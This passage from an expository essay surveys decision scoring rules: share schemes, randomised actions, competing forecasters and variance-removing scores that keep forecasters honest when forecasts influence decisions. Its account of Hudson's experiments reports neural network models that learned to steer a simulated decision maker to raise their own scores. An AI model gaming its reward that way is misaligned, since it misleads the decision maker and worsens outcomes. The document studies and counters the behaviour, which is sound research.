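*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action to a firm and forecasts the action's results. The firm follows the recommendation and pays him according to the forecast and the outcome. The paper proves that a score that never rewards a bad recommendation can give him a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value to the firm, but no more than that. With more than two outcomes, even a firm that states its preferences can't use such a score to also give him a strict incentive to reveal other details, such as the variance or the chance of a particular outcome.

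A simple argument shows the difficulty. Suppose one project is sure to earn 5, and another earns 0 or 10 with equal probability.

1. If honest forecasts for the safe project paid the expert more, the firm could improve the risky project very slightly without closing the gap. He would still recommend the safe one, which is now worse. The same argument applies if the risky project pays him more.
2. So honest forecasts with the same expected value must pay the same, which makes G flat between them.
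3. On a flat stretch, different reports tie. The expert can therefore report a mixture of the two forecasts instead of his own and lose nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the scores that remain as ways of giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If he gets a fixed number of shares, he will recommend the best project. To learn its expected value as well, the firm can sell him shares at a rising price, with the price per share always equal to the number he already holds. If he expects each share to pay 5, he buys 5 shares for a total of 12.5 and expects to receive 25, a profit of 12.5. His expected profit from a project worth 4 would be only 8, so he recommends the better project, and the firm can tell what he thinks it is worth from the number of shares he buys. The same reasoning covers most cases with several experts, so the firm must not let any of them bet against the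 project, since that expert would gain from its failure.

Instead of choosing a shape for the score, a firm can use a share scheme, which ties the forecaster's pay to the firm's own goals. This works only if the firm can put a number on every outcome. A company can use its profits, but a hospital has to weigh survival against disability, which is harder to do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer summarise a method by Chen, Kash and colleagues for eliciting full forecasts for every action. The firm chooses its action at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the score by the probability of the action it took. If it runs A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, it multiplies the score by 100 when it runs B. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster's expected total is her expected score for A plus her expected score for B, and she can no longer gain by steering the choice.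 But the firm must be willing to take its worst action occasionally, and few hospitals would withhold care from one patient in a hundred to test a forecast.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson avoids Othman and Sandholm's result by asking two or more forecasters about the same actions. Each forecaster's final score is their own score under a strictly proper scoring rule minus the average of the others' scores under that rule. With two forecasters, one loses whatever the other gains.

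Paying each forecaster her score minus her rival's removes the incentive to steer the decision, because both are scored on the same action. If the true chance is q, a report p has an expected score of G(q), which is what an honest report would earn, minus the shortfall from reporting p instead of q. Subtracting the rival's score cancels G(q), so each forecaster's expected payment is her rival's shortfall minus her own. An easily predicted campaign raises both scores equally and benefits neither forecaster.

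Suppose that for each campaign the firm believes the more favourable forecast, and then runs whichever campaign looks better. The rival is honest, and the scores are Brier scores:

| Her forecast for A / for B | Campaign the firm runs | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.25 (honest) | A | 0 |
| 0.2 / 0.25 | A | −0.09 |
| 0.5 / 0.6 | B | −0.12 |

She can no longer sway the firm by understating campaign A's prospects, because the firm believes her rival. Exaggerating campaign B's prospects still works, but the firm then scores her on the exaggerated forecast.

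They can't sustain a lie together either. Suppose both say 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The firm runs B and both get zero. Either could then gain 0.09 at the other's expense by reporting the truth about A, which would make the firm run A. Hudson proves in general that honesty is an equilibrium and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it most prefers. The forecasters don't gamble as they would in a contest for a prize, because each receives the full difference in scores and not just a reward for being ahead.

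Hudson also proves that a score must be a strictly proper score minus the average of the other forecasters' scores, apart from a term that depends only on the others' forecasts, if it treats all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike and some decision rule makes it work whatever the decision maker prefers. He concludes that training is unlikely to produce these incentives by accident.

Any symmetric strictly proper score makes honesty optimal for the action taken, but the score's shape still affects whether forecasters are honest about the other actions. Suppose campaign B has a 0.25 chance of success and one forecaster says it has none. Her rival can punish the lie only by getting the firm to run B, which means claiming a chance above 0.5. Under the Brier score he would lose by doing so, because his claim is even further from 0.25 than hers. Under the logarithmic score he would make the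 claim, since she loses an infinite amount if B succeeds. Choosing the action at random can also give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about untaken actions. With competing forecasters, the firm needs to randomise only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth.

Hudson's proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If the rival mistakenly gives campaign B a 0.55 chance, the firm runs B, the worse campaign, while an honest forecaster scores 0.09.

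Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions with better predicted results. Hudson trained models on the logarithmic score and had the training account for how predictions changed the decision, so that models could improve their scores by steering it.

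- Models trained in the usual way ended up the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.
- Models trained in competition became more accurate on both measures, and the decision maker did better. The differences were statistically significant.

In one version, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself. The two always tie, so the model gains nothing by changing the decision and can gain only by making better predictions for each action. This is nearly the same as training with a stop-gradient, and when Hudson applied both methods to models that had already learned to steer, they removed the behavior in almost the same way. A version in which the competing predictions differed slightly removed it faster and more fully. That version did better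 than training without the steering incentive by a statistically significant margin, but its advantage over the frozen-copy version was not significant. The tests used small models and artificial probabilities, and Hudson calls for trials with real data.

### When nobody knows how readers will react

A firm that always takes the action with the best forecast is predictable. Boeken and colleagues consider the more general case, where the action can depend on the forecasts in any way. They prove that, even with perfect separation, essentially no ordinary score can then guarantee an honest forecast for the action someone takes.

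Their proof constructs a perverse decision maker who chooses between an action that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time. He takes the second only if the forecast for it is exactly 0.8. If the forecaster is honest, he takes the first action and her expected Brier score is −0.25. If she reports 0.8 for the second action, he takes it and her expected score is −0.10. Even the forecast for the chosen action is then wrong, whereas in Othman and Sandholm's example it was accurate. The result also holds if every action always has some chance of being taken.

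Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to assume that the decision maker chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast, and to score the forecaster by the utility he then obtains. This aligns her interests with his, but she can still misreport in ways that don't change the action. If he knows that the expected utilities of any two actions always differ by more than some Δ, he can prevent this by adding a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, multiplied by Δ. For the campaigns, let success be worth 1 and Δ be 0.2. With 1 − (x − p)² as the added score, an honest forecaster expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If she steers the firm to B, she can expect at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45.

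The added score strictly rewards an honest forecast of every outcome of the chosen action. This is compatible with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, which covers all possible beliefs, including those under which two actions are almost equally good. The argument above relied on improving the risky project very slightly, and the gap Δ rules that out.

The other way out is to score the shortfall itself. This removes the variance of the outcome, which is what tempts the forecaster to make events more predictable. A single outcome doesn't allow the newspaper to separate the variance from the squared error, but two outcomes do. Suppose it prints the same forecast for two similar concerts, with independent results x₁ and x₂, and pays

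−(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p).

The average of this payment is exactly −(f(p) − p)². A forecaster who says 0.7 gets −0.09 if both concerts sell out, 0.21 if one does and −0.49 if neither does, which averages to zero when the true chance is 0.7. A report of 0.767 averages −0.003, so exaggerating no longer pays. With n concerts, of which a share r sell out, Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared error by

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

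and the forecaster's payment is minus this amount. For two concerts the formulas agree.

This method requires a correct forecast to exist and at least two outcomes to respond to the forecast in the same way, but it doesn't require separation. All the fixed points then earn zero, so the score gives no reason to prefer one over another, as with the treasurer who knew exactly how his donor would respond. When there are several actions, the newspaper needs at least two outcomes for each action taken, and the payment doesn't measure the accuracy of forecasts about actions nobody took.

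Separation also makes retraining much faster. Boeken and colleagues show that if every action still happens sometimes, a single round with enough data produces correct conditional forecasts, because the chance of success under each action doesn't depend on the forecasts.
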